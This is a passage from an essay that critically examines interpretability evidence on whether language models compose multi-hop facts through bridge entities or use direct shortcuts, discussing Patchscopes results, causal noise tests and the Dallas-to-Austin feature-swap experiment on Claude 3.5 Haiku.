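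These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4. In Llama 3, the gap almost disappeared (5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the bridge entity) under one of the paper's strictest filters, which kept only the decoded text most similar to the question. Both entities come from text decoded with Patchscopes, so an early appearance could be a common name generated by chance, or an answer that the later layers worked out during decoding. The bridge entity could also have been present earlier in a form that Patchscopes missed.

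To explain the pattern, the paper suggests that early layers recall many related facts at once, including facts from later in the chain, and that deeper layers select the answer from them. It treats the probability of an answer as a sum over routes. For a two-hop question, this is roughly

P(e3 | question) ≈ P(chain) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct) · P(e3 | direct) + other routes

The paper's causal test adds random noise to the representation of the head entity. It then copies one internal value at a time from this damaged run into a normal run and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. In GPT-J, values from early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than values at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, those early-layer values had a much smaller effect than values at the head entity. The paper concludes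 that direct recall matters more in weaker models.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The damaged run differs from the normal one only in the head entity, so a large effect at the last tokens means information about the head entity had already arrived there and was influencing the answer. That information could be a direct association with the answer, or only the identity of the head entity, which later layers use to find the bridge. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with model ability.

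### Swapping Texas for California

The clearest evidence that a bridge entity changes an answer comes from a single question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Researchers built a replacement model that imitates Haiku's computation with 30 million features. A feature is a unit of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They then used the replacement model to graph how features influenced one another on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dallas features activated Texas features, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features raised the probability of "Austin".

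The graph also had a direct path from the Dallas features to features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used both two-step and shortcut reasoning on this prompt.

Because the replacement model only approximates Haiku, the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

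This result is much stronger evidence than decoding. The prompt still contained "Dallas", yet the model gave the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted. A memorized sentence about Dallas and Austin couldn't produce Sacramento, so some part of the network must look up a capital from a representation of a state, and that part works for California as well as for Texas.

But the swap doesn't show that the direct path contributed nothing when the model answered "Austin". To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than switching it off. They also chose how strongly to activate California, and replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. A strong enough intervention could overcome a direct path that normally contributes a good deal.

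The Dallas example may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they present the successes. They describe these cases as proof that a mechanism exists, but the cases don't show how often models use it. Dallas and Austin are large cities in the same state and appear together in a lot of text, so the SOCRATES document search would exclude this question. A direct path from Dallas to Austin is also more likely than one between two names that never share a document.

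### Why two routes are hard to separate

Many parts of a network add to the score of each possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the most probable answer. Two routes can therefore support the same answer at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 2 points from the route through Texas and 2 points from the direct route from Dallas. The table shows the model's answer with both routes in place and with one removed.

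| Best score of any other answer | Both routes | Texas route only | Direct route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| 3 | Austin | another answer | another answer |

When the best competitor has 1 point, removing either route leaves the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. If the competitor has 3 points instead, both routes seem essential because removing either one changes the answer. The two routes contribute the same amount in both cases, and labelling the answer "composed" or "shortcut" would be misleading in either case.

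Real networks are harder to analyse because the routes can interact. A direct association with Austin might make the model more likely to represent Texas, and other parts of the network may compensate when a researcher removes one route. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues both acknowledge that they may not have examined every pathway. *Opening the Black Box* argues that natural training data contains so many misleading cues that it is difficult to distinguish a reasoning circuit from a reliable shortcut.

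A researcher could still test whether Dallas affects the answer only through Texas. The test would set the bridge entity to Texas in prompts about different cities and compare the results:

P("Austin" | bridge set to Texas, city is Dallas) = P("Austin" | bridge set to Texas, city is Oakland)

If the two probabilities are equal for many cities, the city has no separate influence on the answer. If "Austin" is more likely with Dallas, the difference measures the direct route's contribution. The comparison has to use probabilities because the model could answer "Austin" both times even if Dallas made that answer more likely.

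Setting the bridge entity exactly is difficult because a model may represent it in several layers and at several positions, and the researcher has to replace all of these representations. In the Oakland prompt, any remaining trace of California would lower the probability of "Austin" and look like a direct effect of the city. Activating the Texas features too strongly would instead push the probability of "Austin" close to 1 in both prompts, hiding a direct route that the model normally uses.
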